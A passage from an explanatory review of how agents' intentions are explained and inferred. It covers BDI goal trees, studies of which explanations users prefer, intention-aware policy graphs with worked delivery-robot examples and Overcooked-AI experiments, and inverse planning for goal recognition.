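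4. It acts, by carrying out the next step. A step can also be a smaller goal that needs a plan of its own.
5. It reconsiders. If the doctor has cancelled the prescription, the program drops the intention. If somebody has blocked the long corridor, it looks for another plan.

Agents differ in how they update their goals. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) sets out a cycle in which each round begins by dropping every goal the agent has already achieved. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) adopts all its desires as goals at once, without filtering them first, which is a common simplification when the set of tasks is fixed.

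### The robot's goals as a tree

Plans that call for smaller goals, which have plans of their own, form a tree. Part of the robot's tree might look like this:

- Deliver medicine to Ward 6 (do all of these in order)
  - Collect the medicine
  - Reach Ward 6 (choose one of these)
    - Take the short corridor, if it is clear
    - Take the long corridor, if it is clear: drive to the door, signal it to open, drive through
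    - Take the lift, if it is running
  - Hand the medicine to a nurse

The tree contains every way the robot could make the delivery. A record of one trip shows which branches it took.

### From the tree to an answer

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, turned such trees into answers to questions of the form "why did you do X?" Their example is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine requires a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has a machine that makes good free coffee, but it is in her office, so he can use it only when she is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. One day a staff card is available, Jo has money and Ann is out, so he goes to the shop. To explain why, the program works through the tree:

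1. It checks that the action is in the record. If Jo never went to the shop, the question makes no sense.
2. It looks for the goal that the action served by going up the tree. It skips any goal that offered a choice of methods, because the method chosen is more informative. "I wanted to get coffee from the shop" already implies "I wanted coffee".
3. It adds the beliefs that made this option available. Jo had money.
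4. It adds the reasons why other options were unavailable. Ann was not in her office.
5. It compares the chosen option with any others that were available. Jo could have had kitchen coffee, but he preferred the shop's because it was better.

Winikoff and colleagues call the goals in step 2 desires. Since the agent is acting on them, they are intentions in Bratman's sense.

Step 5 needs information that an ordinary tree doesn't contain, so each option is labelled with its quality, cost and distance, and the agent ranks the three. In the explanations, these preferences are "valuings", Malle's term for a third kind of reason, which directly expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. If Jo had settled for the kitchen, the program could have explained that the coffee there was worse but cheaper and closer. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues,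 had earlier used values to select plans in BDI agents.

The program's explanations can also include what an action prepared for and what had failed before it. For example, one explanation is that Jo paid in order to get his coffee. If he had first walked to Ann's office and found that she had just left for a meeting, the explanation for going to the shop would include that failed attempt.

For the robot at the door, the same procedure would produce an explanation like this: "I wanted to deliver medicine to Ward 6 by the long corridor. The long corridor was clear and the short one was blocked. I preferred the long corridor to the lift."

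Answers from larger trees can get long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens them by keeping only the items relevant to the question. Suppose the agent fetched its own staff card and got coffee from the kitchen. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six items, including Ann's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two, that the agent had a card and that it preferred using its own. Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full answers had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer. If the questioner doesn't name an alternative, the program combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have taken at that point.

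### What listeners preferred

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, report three studies of simulated characters whose behaviour came from goal trees. In the first, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a fire on a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal.

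The other two studies disagree about whether beliefs or goals are more useful. In the second study, 20 people with no knowledge of firefighting chose among four explanations for each of a firefighter's actions. When the action was one of several alternatives, they chose the belief directly above it in the tree 85% of the time and the goal directly above it 8% of the time. In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5. Goals scored higher than beliefs for every type of action, though no type of explanation averaged more than 3.4. Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers need beliefs more because beliefs are harder to guess from the situation, and they recommend giving both by default. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues also concluded from the pancake study that every action seemed to need at least one element besides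 the goal (*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*).

Neither group of researchers had included values. When Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of a coffee choice, the two ranked highest both included values. One combined values with beliefs, and the other made a specific comparison, for example that the chosen coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The explanation that gave a goal and an enabling belief, as Harbers had proposed, ranked lower.

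Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, repeated the exercise with a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Including a value in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a goal. Mentioning what the action prepared for made an explanation less popular, but only the longest of the five explanations mentioned this, so its length may have been the reason.

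Stating the goal probably added little because users could guess that the assistant was trying to get them home, but not why it had picked the bus. Similarly, a nurse expecting medicine may learn more from "the short corridor was blocked" than from the robot's destination.

Winikoff's 2026 study also tested whether an explanation was better than none. Winikoff showed people a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each, and gave them a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. After he removed careless and inconsistent responses, 104 people remained. Those who got contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who got full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who got no explanation did. In two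 of the six situations, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none.

Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Contrastive explanations, which give reasons for doing one thing rather than another, can also fail if they address the wrong alternative. In one situation, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead, but not that the pancake was ready to flip, which may be what people wanted to know.

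All these studies measured preferences, trust or people's own sense of understanding. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* proposes a more objective measure, whether people can predict the agent's behaviour after an explanation, but none of the studies used it.

### The ladder of intentions

If the nurse is not satisfied with the answer that the robot was going to Ward 6, she can ask why it went there before charging its battery. *Ladder of intentions* (2025), by Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, arranges such questions in levels, from a single action up to the designer's purposes. Each level contains the causes of the one below. Montese (2026) summarises the questions at each level in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, and the table applies them to the robot.

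| Question | What the answer cites | The robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you turn left? | The plan | I was taking the long corridor, and my map showed it on the left. |
| Why were you following that plan? | The intention | I was taking medicine to Ward 6, and I believed the long corridor was clear. |
| Why did you pursue that intention? | The priorities among desires | I put deliveries before charging unless my battery is low. |
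| Why do you have those priorities? | The designer's intentions | My manufacturer wanted wards to get their medicine on time. |

The agent's beliefs connect each level to the one above it. For example, a robot turns left because it has a plan and believes turning left will carry it out. A wrong belief at any level can therefore produce a bad action even if everything above it is sensible.

A BDI program can answer the first two questions from its plans and goals, and the third if it stores its priorities. It may contain nothing about the fourth, so the nurse might have to ask the manufacturer. The ladder also covers agents that learn from rewards or use language models, so researchers can put the same questions to all of them, though getting answers is harder. Montese notes that most existing methods explain single actions and fewer explain the policy behind them.

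### What the record guarantees

In a BDI agent, the goal triggers a plan and the plan contains the action. An explanation that correctly reports this names a goal that helped produce the action. This deals with Davidson's problem of an agent that has several reasons and acts on only one. If the robot takes the long corridor with a half-empty battery, the technician can look up which goal triggered the plan to find out whether it was delivering or charging, without having to cancel the order.

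The explanation has to come from what the agent did on that occasion. The tree alone does not record times, so it cannot distinguish between repeated actions. If the robot stopped at the same door twice, once on the way to Ward 6 and once on the way to Ward 9, "why did you stop there?" has two answers. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore computes explanations from a time-stamped record of the agent's beliefs, plans and steps, and attaches a time to every reason. The prototype shows that this is feasible, but it ignores any conditions for an action that the programmer did not state. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, also uses an execution record, to answer questions of the form "why X rather than Y?"

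Even an accurate record depends on how the programmer organised and named the goals. Harbers and colleagues note that two trees can produce identical behaviour but different explanations, because the same action sits under a different goal in each. If an action is one of several alternatives, citing the goal directly above it may add nothing, as in "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". For such actions, Harbers and colleagues recommend citing the goal one level higher, such as buying ingredients.

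Winikoff's 2026 method explains an agent's choice among several available options as a preference for the one it took. This is misleading if the program took the first option on its list. The method has a separate category for choices made in a fixed order, but the programmer has to use it.

The record also doesn't show whether the goal was good. The robot can correctly report that it was taking medicine to Ward 6, even though the patient had moved to Ward 9 that morning.

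### When a learned component chooses the action

Many newer agents combine this architecture with machine learning, and the effect on explanations depends on which part of the agent is learned. If a neural network only interprets the robot's camera images, it may wrongly classify a corridor as blocked for reasons that nobody can trace, but the written program still uses that belief to choose a plan. The explanation "I was going to Ward 6 and believed the short corridor was blocked" is therefore still true.

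If a network instead chooses among the written plans, the record still shows the goal and the options, but no longer shows why the robot took the long corridor rather than the lift. The network's scores may not correspond to anything like cost or distance.

The guarantee fails when the network chooses the actions themselves. The program may still store "current goal: Ward 6" and pass it to the network along with the camera images, but nothing ensures that the network uses it. If the network steers by the blue sign at the ward's door and the hospital moves the sign, the robot will go to the sign's new location, even though the record still gives Ward 6 as the goal.

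Learned planning is already common. Agiollo and Omicini found 62 projects that used machine learning for planning in BDI or similar agents, and 51 of them generated new plans, many with language models. Only a few wrote the plans in a rigorous symbolic form. Other projects represent intentions as patterns of numbers inside a network, and Agiollo and Omicini warn that nobody can check what such an agent intends. *AgentSpeaX* similarly points out that plans from language models lack the stable structure that an explanation could refer to.

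One remedy is to let the learned model suggest goals but not adopt them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that a suggested goal should become an intention only after passing a check, such as a feasibility test or human approval. The program around the model then treats the intention as a contract, with conditions that must hold before, during and after the action. This produces a reliable record of which goals the agent adopted and when, but not of why the model suggested them. If the model also controls the robot's movements, the technician has to test the stored goal's effect by changing it and watching where the robot goes, as she would with a robot whose program she could not read.

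## How can intentions be computed from observed behaviour alone?

A technician who cannot read the robot's program can still follow the robot around the hospital and record what it does. After enough trips, she can estimate how likely it is to deliver the medicine from any point on its route. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues proposed using this probability to measure the robot's intention in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), and described the method more compactly in *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025). The method needs no access to the robot's program, training or rewards, but someone has to suggest goals the robot might have.

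### From recordings to a graph

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour as a network. Each node is a simplified situation, such as "in the corridor with medicine", and each arrow gives the probability that the agent takes a certain action in one situation and ends up in the other. The technique goes back to *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), in which Hayes and Shah built a system that let robots describe their own behaviour to the people working beside them. It worked for robots that ran on hand-written rules and for robots that had learned by trial and error. For example, a robot could explain that it moves north when it is carrying a part and is south of the delivery area.

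That answer gives the circumstances of a single action but no purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added purposes later, but they build the underlying graph in much the same way:

1. Record the agent. The technician notes each situation the robot is in, what it does and what happens next. She should keep as much detail as she can, because she may later want to describe the situations differently.
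2. Simplify the situations. She replaces the raw readings with a few statements that are either true or false, called predicates, such as "the robot is carrying medicine". All moments with the same true statements count as one situation.
3. Count. If the robot was in the corridor 1,000 times and drove on to the door 800 times, the arrow from the corridor to the door gets a probability of 0.8.

Researchers write the probability on an arrow as P(s′, a | s), where s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. It is the product of two others:

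P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s)

P(a | s) is the agent's policy, estimated from its behaviour. P(s′ | a, s) describes how the surroundings respond, for example how often a door opens when the robot signals it. The technician also records P(s), the share of observations in which the robot was in situation s.

The program calculates the probability of a longer route by multiplying the probabilities of the steps along it. This assumes the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present situation and not on how the robot got there.

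If there are too few predicates, the graph lumps together situations in which the agent behaves differently, but if there are too many, most situations occur only once or twice in the recordings and the probabilities are little better than guesses. The predicates also have to mean something to the person who wants the explanation. A program can choose them by looking for differences in the agent's actions, but it may produce a category like "high sugar" with a cut-off that has no meaning to people.

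One way to compare sets of predicates is to measure how uncertain the agent's next action is in each situation, using the same entropy formula as for Dennett's dot patterns. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an imaginary agent at a traffic light to show why this can mislead. The agent moves up only when the light is green, which is rare. On yellow it always moves left, and on red it picks at random among the three directions other than up. A graph that merges yellow with green has lower entropy than one that merges yellow with red, because it keeps the random behaviour on red separate. But it hides the most important fact about the agent, that it moves up only on green.

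### Adding a desire

In this method, the observer writes down each desire as a hypothesis; the program does not find it in the agent. A desire consists of a set of situations, S_d, and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in any of them. For the delivery robot, S_d could be every situation in which it is at the door of Ward 6 with the medicine, and a_d would be handing the medicine over. For a cleaning robot's desire to recharge, S_d could be every situation in which its battery is low and it is next to the charger, and a_d would be docking.

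With the graph, one can quickly check how often the agent is in a position to fulfil the desire and how often it then does so. If the robot regularly reached the ward's door with medicine but never handed it over, the technician could drop the hypothesis.

These checks say nothing about the rest of the robot's day. Most of the time it is nowhere near the door, and the nurse may want to know why it is in the corridor. The method therefore calculates, for every situation in the graph, the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This is the intention score, I_d(s):

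I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last situation on the path)

The sum covers every path that starts at s and ends in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(path) is the product of the probabilities on its arrows.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor with the medicine. It drives on to the door with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves for good. At the door, it hands over the medicine with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves for good, so its score there is 0.9. Only one path leads from the corridor to the door, so its score in the corridor is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Once it has left, its score is 0.

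The program calculates the scores backwards. It starts at the door with 0.9, passes 80% of that back to the corridor, and continues to whatever comes before it, such as the pharmacy. In a graph with loops this could go on forever, so the program stops following a branch when the amount it would pass back falls below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. It also never passes anything back through a completed delivery, because the score would then count how many deliveries to expect, and a robot about to make three in a row could score 3.

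### The commitment threshold

A score of 0.1 hardly justifies telling the nurse that the robot intends to deliver her medicine. The observer therefore sets a commitment threshold, C, and attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. A sceptical observer chooses a high threshold.

Two figures measure the drawbacks of the choice. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure how interpretable the behaviour is with the attributed intention probability, which is the share of the agent's time in which the observer can name an intention. They measure how reliable the explanations are with the expected intention, which is the average score in those situations, weighted by how often each occurs. It estimates how often the agent will fulfil an intention once the observer has attributed it.

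Suppose the robot spends 30% of its time in the corridor, 20% at the door and 50% away. With C = 0.5, both the corridor and the door count, and the expected fulfilment is (0.3 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.9) ÷ 0.5, or about 79%. With C = 0.8, only the door counts.

| Commitment threshold | Where the robot has an intention | Share of its time | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Corridor and door | 50% | 79% |
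| 0.8 | Door only | 20% | 90% |

The explanations are right more often with the higher threshold, but a nurse who sees the robot in the corridor gets none. Neither threshold gives an explanation for the half of its time that the robot spends away. To explain that, the observer would have to suggest another desire, such as recharging. When there are several desires, the overall figures use the highest score in each situation.

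### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

With the scores in place, the program can answer three kinds of question.

The simplest question is "What do you intend to do?" The program answers by listing every desire whose score in the present situation reaches the threshold. In the corridor, with C = 0.5, the answer is "deliver the medicine (0.72)".

To answer "How do you plan to do it?", the program picks the highest-scoring situation that can follow the present one and repeats this until the desire can be fulfilled. The robot would answer "drive on to the door, then hand over the medicine". This answer is optimistic because it leaves out everything that could go wrong. A second version follows the graph at random many times and records which runs succeed and which fall below the threshold.

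"Why did you do that?" requires comparing scores before and after the action:

Expected increase = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

Driving on raises the robot's score by 0.18, from 0.72 to 0.9, so the program can output the explanation that the robot drove on in order to deliver the medicine. Turning back lowers the score by 0.72, so the intention to deliver the medicine cannot explain that action.

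An action can be sensible even if it will probably fail, such as buying a lottery ticket to get rich. So if the expected increase is not positive, the program also calculates how likely the action is to leave the score at least as high as before, and what the score would then be. If an action fails both tests for every intention that the agent has at that moment, the program classes it as unintentional. This only means that none of the desires on the observer's list explains it.

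The size of an increase is easy to misread because it depends on what else the agent does. In the corridor, the robot's score rises by 0.18 eight times in ten and falls by 0.72 twice in ten, so the average change is zero. The average change is always zero outside S_d, because the score there is itself an average of the scores that follow. An action can therefore raise the expected score only if the agent sometimes does something worse. If the robot never turned back, its score would be 0.9 in both places and driving on would not raise it, even though the robot would be more dependable. Driving on would then pass only the second test, which actions that leave the score unchanged also pass.

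The program can compare two actions by answering "why" for each, as long as the agent has tried both in that situation. It can't explain why the robot did not take the lift if nobody has ever seen the robot take it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that a full answer to "why not?" needs a causal model of what would have happened, which observed frequencies alone do not provide. The graph also omits what Malle calls the causal history of reasons, such as how the manufacturer trained the robot.

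### Two cooks in a simulated kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents make onion soup together. An agent has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and take it to a serving counter. Only the last step earns points. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

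The researchers studied three pairs of agents. In the first, both agents had learned the game from scratch by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. In the second, one agent imitated recordings of human players and its partner had learned to work with it. The third included an agent that chose every action at random, as a baseline. The researchers stopped training before the learning agents had found the best strategy, so those agents sometimes behaved erratically.

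To build the graphs, the researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. Their predicates covered what the agent was holding, how far along each pot was and which move would bring the agent closer to each item. Some versions added the partner's position and what it was holding. They proposed three desires: to put an onion in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot that already had some, and to serve soup. They set the commitment threshold at 0.5.

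The best result came from a kitchen divided by a counter, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other. The agent that had learned from scratch and worked on the side with the pots had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with an expected fulfilment of 91%. Its partner had none, because it could not reach a pot or the serving counter and so could never fulfil any of the three desires. To attribute intentions to the partner, an observer would have to add other desires, such as passing an onion across the counter.

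In a second, cramped kitchen, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. The agents that served had an intention only 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. When they had one, their expected fulfilment was very high.

The random agent also had a high expected fulfilment, but only in situations where it spent less than 0.1% of its time. In these, it was so close to finishing a task that random moves would probably complete it. The expected fulfilment would therefore be misleading without the share of time spent in those situations. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, likewise warns that a random agent might seem to pursue a goal by chance.

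An explanation can lead to a discovery about an agent. In one case, the agent that had learned to work with the human imitator was standing in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hands. It seemed ready to serve soup, yet its score for serving was only 0.505. Asked how the agent would serve, the program answered that it would pick up the soup, go right, go down and serve. Asked why it would pick up the soup, the program answered that this raised the score by 0.08. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues looked into the low score and found that the partner was standing near the dishes and often took one too. With a dish in its hands and no soup to put in it, the partner stopped cooking. The first agent therefore gave up on serving about half the time and left it to the partner.

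The researchers also had this agent play a new episode in the divided kitchen and plotted its scores at each step. Between about steps 200 and 280, no score reached the threshold. Both pots were full of soup, so the only useful thing left was to serve it, but the agent needed a dish and its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. The agent still had its purpose in the ordinary sense, but it had no way to act on it, and the score fell because delivery had become unlikely.

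After step 300, the agent stood next to the serving counter holding soup, but kept turning and trying to pick up an onion from the counter between the two cooks. The recordings contained no such situation, so the graph had no scores for it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep that counter clear, because the cooks could not pass dishes across it when it was full, and that it had never seen an onion there while holding soup.

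### Does a high score mean that the agent wants the result?

In the stretch without a dish, the score fell because of what the partner did, although the agent may have been as eager to serve as before. Montese traces this to the formula for I_d(s), which multiplies the agent's choices, P(a | s), by the responses of its surroundings, P(s′ | a, s). An observer therefore cannot tell whether a score is high because the agent favours the result or because the result is easy to reach.

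The delivery robot scores 0.72 in the corridor because it sometimes turns back or fails to hand over the medicine, although nothing prevents it from delivering. A second robot always tries to deliver but also scores 0.72, because a faulty door lets it through only 72% of the time. A nurse would want to know which robot she was dealing with, since the first may need new software and the second only a repaired door.

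Montese proposes to fix this by also computing potential intention, the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind. The first robot's potential intention is 1, so its score of 0.72 shows that it is not doing all it could. The second robot's potential intention is 0.72, which it already reaches. Montese describes this as ongoing work.

Potential intention doesn't deal with results that the agent cannot avoid. Suppose that a third robot's only route out of the pharmacy goes past a noticeboard. Its score for passing the noticeboard is 1 and its potential intention is also 1, but this is no sign that it cares about noticeboards. An earlier measure covers this case by including the worst the agent could do. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, define the intention-quotient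 as

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability that the agent reaches the result with its actual policy. P_max and P_min are the probabilities with the best and worst policies for reaching it. The difference between P_max and P_min is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices can affect the probability of the result.

| Robot | Actual probability | Highest possible | Lowest possible | Scope of agency | Intention-quotient |
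|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes gives up on the delivery | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Always tries, but the door is faulty | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Has to pass the noticeboard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intentional behaviour only if the quotient and the scope of agency are high enough. If the quotient is below a second, lower threshold, they conclude that the agent was not acting towards the result. If the quotient is between the two thresholds, or the scope is too small, they draw no conclusion and examine similar scenarios. They also leave unrealistic policies out of the comparison, such as stopping a car for no reason. For the third robot, this would exclude a policy of never leaving the pharmacy.

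Their method needs the agent's policy and a model of its surroundings. A policy graph contains estimates of both, but only for actions that the agent has tried, so the highest and lowest probabilities calculated from it can be wrong. If the robot has never turned back, the graph contains no worse alternative, and the scope of agency comes out as zero even though the robot is dependable. Potential intention has a similar problem if there is a better route that the robot never takes. The technician therefore needs another source of information about untried actions, such as a floor plan, a simulator or permission to experiment.

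### Checking the scores against new behaviour

In the kitchen experiments, the 91% expected fulfilment is an average of intention scores that come from the same recordings as the graph. It is the graph's prediction, not a count of how often the agent later did what the explanation implied. The two would agree if the graph were accurate, but a graph that leaves out something important can have errors that do not show up in its own figures.

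Suppose half of the robot's trips are to Ward 6 and half to Ward 9, and both routes begin in the same corridor. The robot always follows its order, but the technician's predicates don't include the order. Her graph will give each ward a score of 0.5 in the corridor. With C = 0.5, she would say that the robot intends to visit both wards on every trip, and with C = 0.6 that it intends to visit neither. The expected fulfilment of 50% is correct as an average over many trips, although the robot was never undecided. She could fix this by adding the order to her predicates, if she has a way to see it.

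Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested the graph by building a substitute agent that chooses its actions with the graph's probabilities, then comparing its points with the original's. In the divided kitchen, substituting for the agent that had the 77% and 91% scores reduced the pair's 395 points by only about 20, which suggests that the graph had captured what mattered to the agent's performance.

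The agent that had learned to work with the human imitator gave more worrying results. It and its partner averaged 108 points in the same kitchen. The substitute lost all of them with the simplest predicates, but did as well as the original with predicates for the partner's position. The share of time with an intention and the expected fulfilment were nearly the same for both graphs, whatever the threshold, so the reliability score barely distinguished a graph that could reproduce the agent's success from one that could not. The lost points don't prove that the explanations were wrong, because an agent that picks actions at random from a graph can get stuck for trivial reasons, but they are a reason not to rely on the score alone.

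A more direct test would be to build the graph from some of the recordings and try it on the rest. For every moment in the new recordings when the robot has an attributed intention, the technician could note whether the delivery followed. If the graph predicts that it follows 79% of the time and she counts 55%, the graph is missing something. The extra episode in the divided kitchen was a limited version of this test. High scores were mostly followed by the result they predicted, but this was only one episode, and it ended in a situation that was not in the graph.

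### When the robot always comes back

The delivery example assumed that the robot left for good if it gave up. A real one would probably return. Suppose that whenever it leaves without delivering, it later comes back to the corridor with the medicine, and call its score in the corridor x. It delivers on the first attempt with probability 0.72, and with probability 0.28 it ends up in the corridor again:

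x = 0.72 + 0.28x

The only solution is x = 1. The score is also 1 at the door and while the robot is away, because the robot will eventually deliver the medicine, even if it spends a week elsewhere first. Since every score is 1, no action raises the score, and no threshold can distinguish a robot on its way to the ward from one that has wandered off.

The cut-off of 0.0001 has little effect in such a small graph, where it lowers the corridor's score to about 0.998. It can have a much larger effect in a large graph, because the program applies it to each path separately. A path of 11 moves, each with a probability of 0.4, has a probability of about 0.00004, so the program drops it even if there are thousands of others like it. This is probably why the kitchen agents, which can serve soup again and again, did not score close to 1 everywhere.

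In practice, the score measures whether the agent will fulfil the desire fairly soon, but how soon depends on the cut-off and on how finely the observer divides up the situations, since finer divisions split the same behaviour into more paths, each less probable. A stated time limit would be easier to interpret. The nurse would understand "an 80% chance of delivery within ten minutes", and the technician could check it by timing deliveries.

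### Who writes the list of desires?

The method can only confirm or reject desires that somebody has thought of. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that people who suggest a desire already know why they would expect the agent to have it. A program that searched for desires by itself might pick up accidental patterns, and someone would then have to work out why the agent would want such a thing.

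When the list of desires is incomplete, the observer can look for long stretches without an intention and ask what the agent might have been doing. She should also look for stretches in which an intention seemed strong but was not fulfilled. The agent may have switched to a more urgent goal, or the predicates may have merged two different situations. She then revises the list or the predicates and rebuilds the graph. For example, *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) could not properly explain why a car had braked for another vehicle, probably because its list of desires did not include avoiding obstacles.

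Repeated revision is also risky, because the observer can always explain more of the agent's time by adding desires, and the easiest to add are those the agent can hardly fail to fulfil. A "desire" to move forward in a corridor would score well on both measures, but the nurse would learn nothing from it, much as with Dennett's example of a lectern said to want to stay where it is. The score also doesn't distinguish the delivery from anything that reliably accompanies it, such as wear on the corridor floor or arrival at the blue sign beside the ward's door.

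## How far does behaviour settle which goal an agent has?

The technician has to record many trips to build a policy graph, but a nurse who sees the robot only once can often guess where it is going. If it turns away from the charging station at a junction, it probably isn't going there to charge. Researchers call the calculation behind such guesses inverse planning, because it reverses a planner's task of finding actions that would achieve a goal. The observer starts from the actions and works out which goal would make them sensible. When the observer chooses from a list of candidate goals, computer scientists call the task goal recognition.

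### Planning in reverse

The observer assumes that the agent acts more or less rationally. For each candidate goal, she works out how likely an agent with that goal would have been to do what this one did. She then applies Bayes' rule, which for two goals is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(action | one goal) ÷ P(action | other goal)

Suppose the robot leaves the pharmacy for Ward 6 as often as for the charger, so the odds are 1 to 1 before it moves. It then makes two turns.

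| What the robot does | Probability if going to Ward 6 | Probability if going to the charger | Ratio | Odds on Ward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pharmacy | | | | 1 to 1 |
| Makes its first turn | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Makes its second turn | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |

Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6. The probability had been 0.75 after the first turn, but it fell because the second turn was more likely if the agent's goal was the charger.

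*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives the probabilities in the middle columns from costs. Each step has a cost until the agent reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational agent takes the route with the lowest total cost. To allow for mistakes, the paper makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action.

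Suppose the robot can turn left or right at the first junction. Turning left makes a trip to Ward 6 ten seconds shorter than turning right, and a trip to the charger ten seconds longer. If β is 0.11 per second, the robot turns left with probability 0.75 when going to the ward and 0.25 when going to the charger, as in the table. If β is 0, it picks a direction at random and the observer learns nothing from the turn. If β is 0.5, a left turn is 148 times as likely when the robot is going to the ward as when it is going to the charger. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how rational the observer assumes the robot is.

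Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap, and in others it was solid. When an alien walked around the wall instead of taking a short cut through the gap to goal B, people thought it less likely to be going to B than when the wall was solid. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path before judging which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

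The researchers compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule. The table shows how closely each correlated with people's answers, where 1 is perfect.

| Assumption about the alien | Judgements during the trip | Judgements afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It has one final goal but may stop somewhere first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
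| It is going wherever its latest step points | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People evidently allowed for agents changing their goals. The simple rule did nearly as well because the latest step usually pointed to the right goal. It did worse when the latest step suited goals A and B equally and only the earlier detour around the wall favoured A. These correlations are evidence about how people reason, but they don't measure whether people would be right about a real agent.

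### Using a planner to recognise goals

Ordinary planning software can do the same job. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, run a planner twice for each candidate goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

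P(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

For the robot's left turn, Δ is −10 seconds for the ward and +10 for the charger, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 again. The observer needs a list of possible goals and a correct model of what each action does. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that she and the agent both know the starting situation. She can miss some of the actions, and she doesn't need recordings of earlier trips or a library of known plans.

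The 2009 version of the method accepted a goal only if the observed actions were part of an optimal plan for it. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. Its path isn't optimal for any of them, so the 2009 version would reject all six. The newer version ranks them. After six steps, including the observed path adds about 3.2 to the cost of reaching goal A but only 0.8 to the cost of reaching goal C, so C is more likely. After 11 steps, the method correctly picks E.

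In one test, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Given only a tenth of the agent's actions, the method always ranked the right word first, but an average of six words tied for first place. Given all the actions, the average fell to 1.13. For these results, the method used a planner that finds optimal plans and took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. With a faster planner that stopped at its first solution, it took under a minute, but ranked the right word first only 73% of the time even when given all the actions.

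An agent's most likely goal may not be its actual goal, even if the agent acts perfectly. If the left corridor is the only way to Ward 6 but one of two equally good ways to Ward 9, a left turn makes Ward 6 the more likely goal. An observer would be right to guess Ward 6, but on some trips the agent will be going to Ward 9.

### Which action was the evidence?

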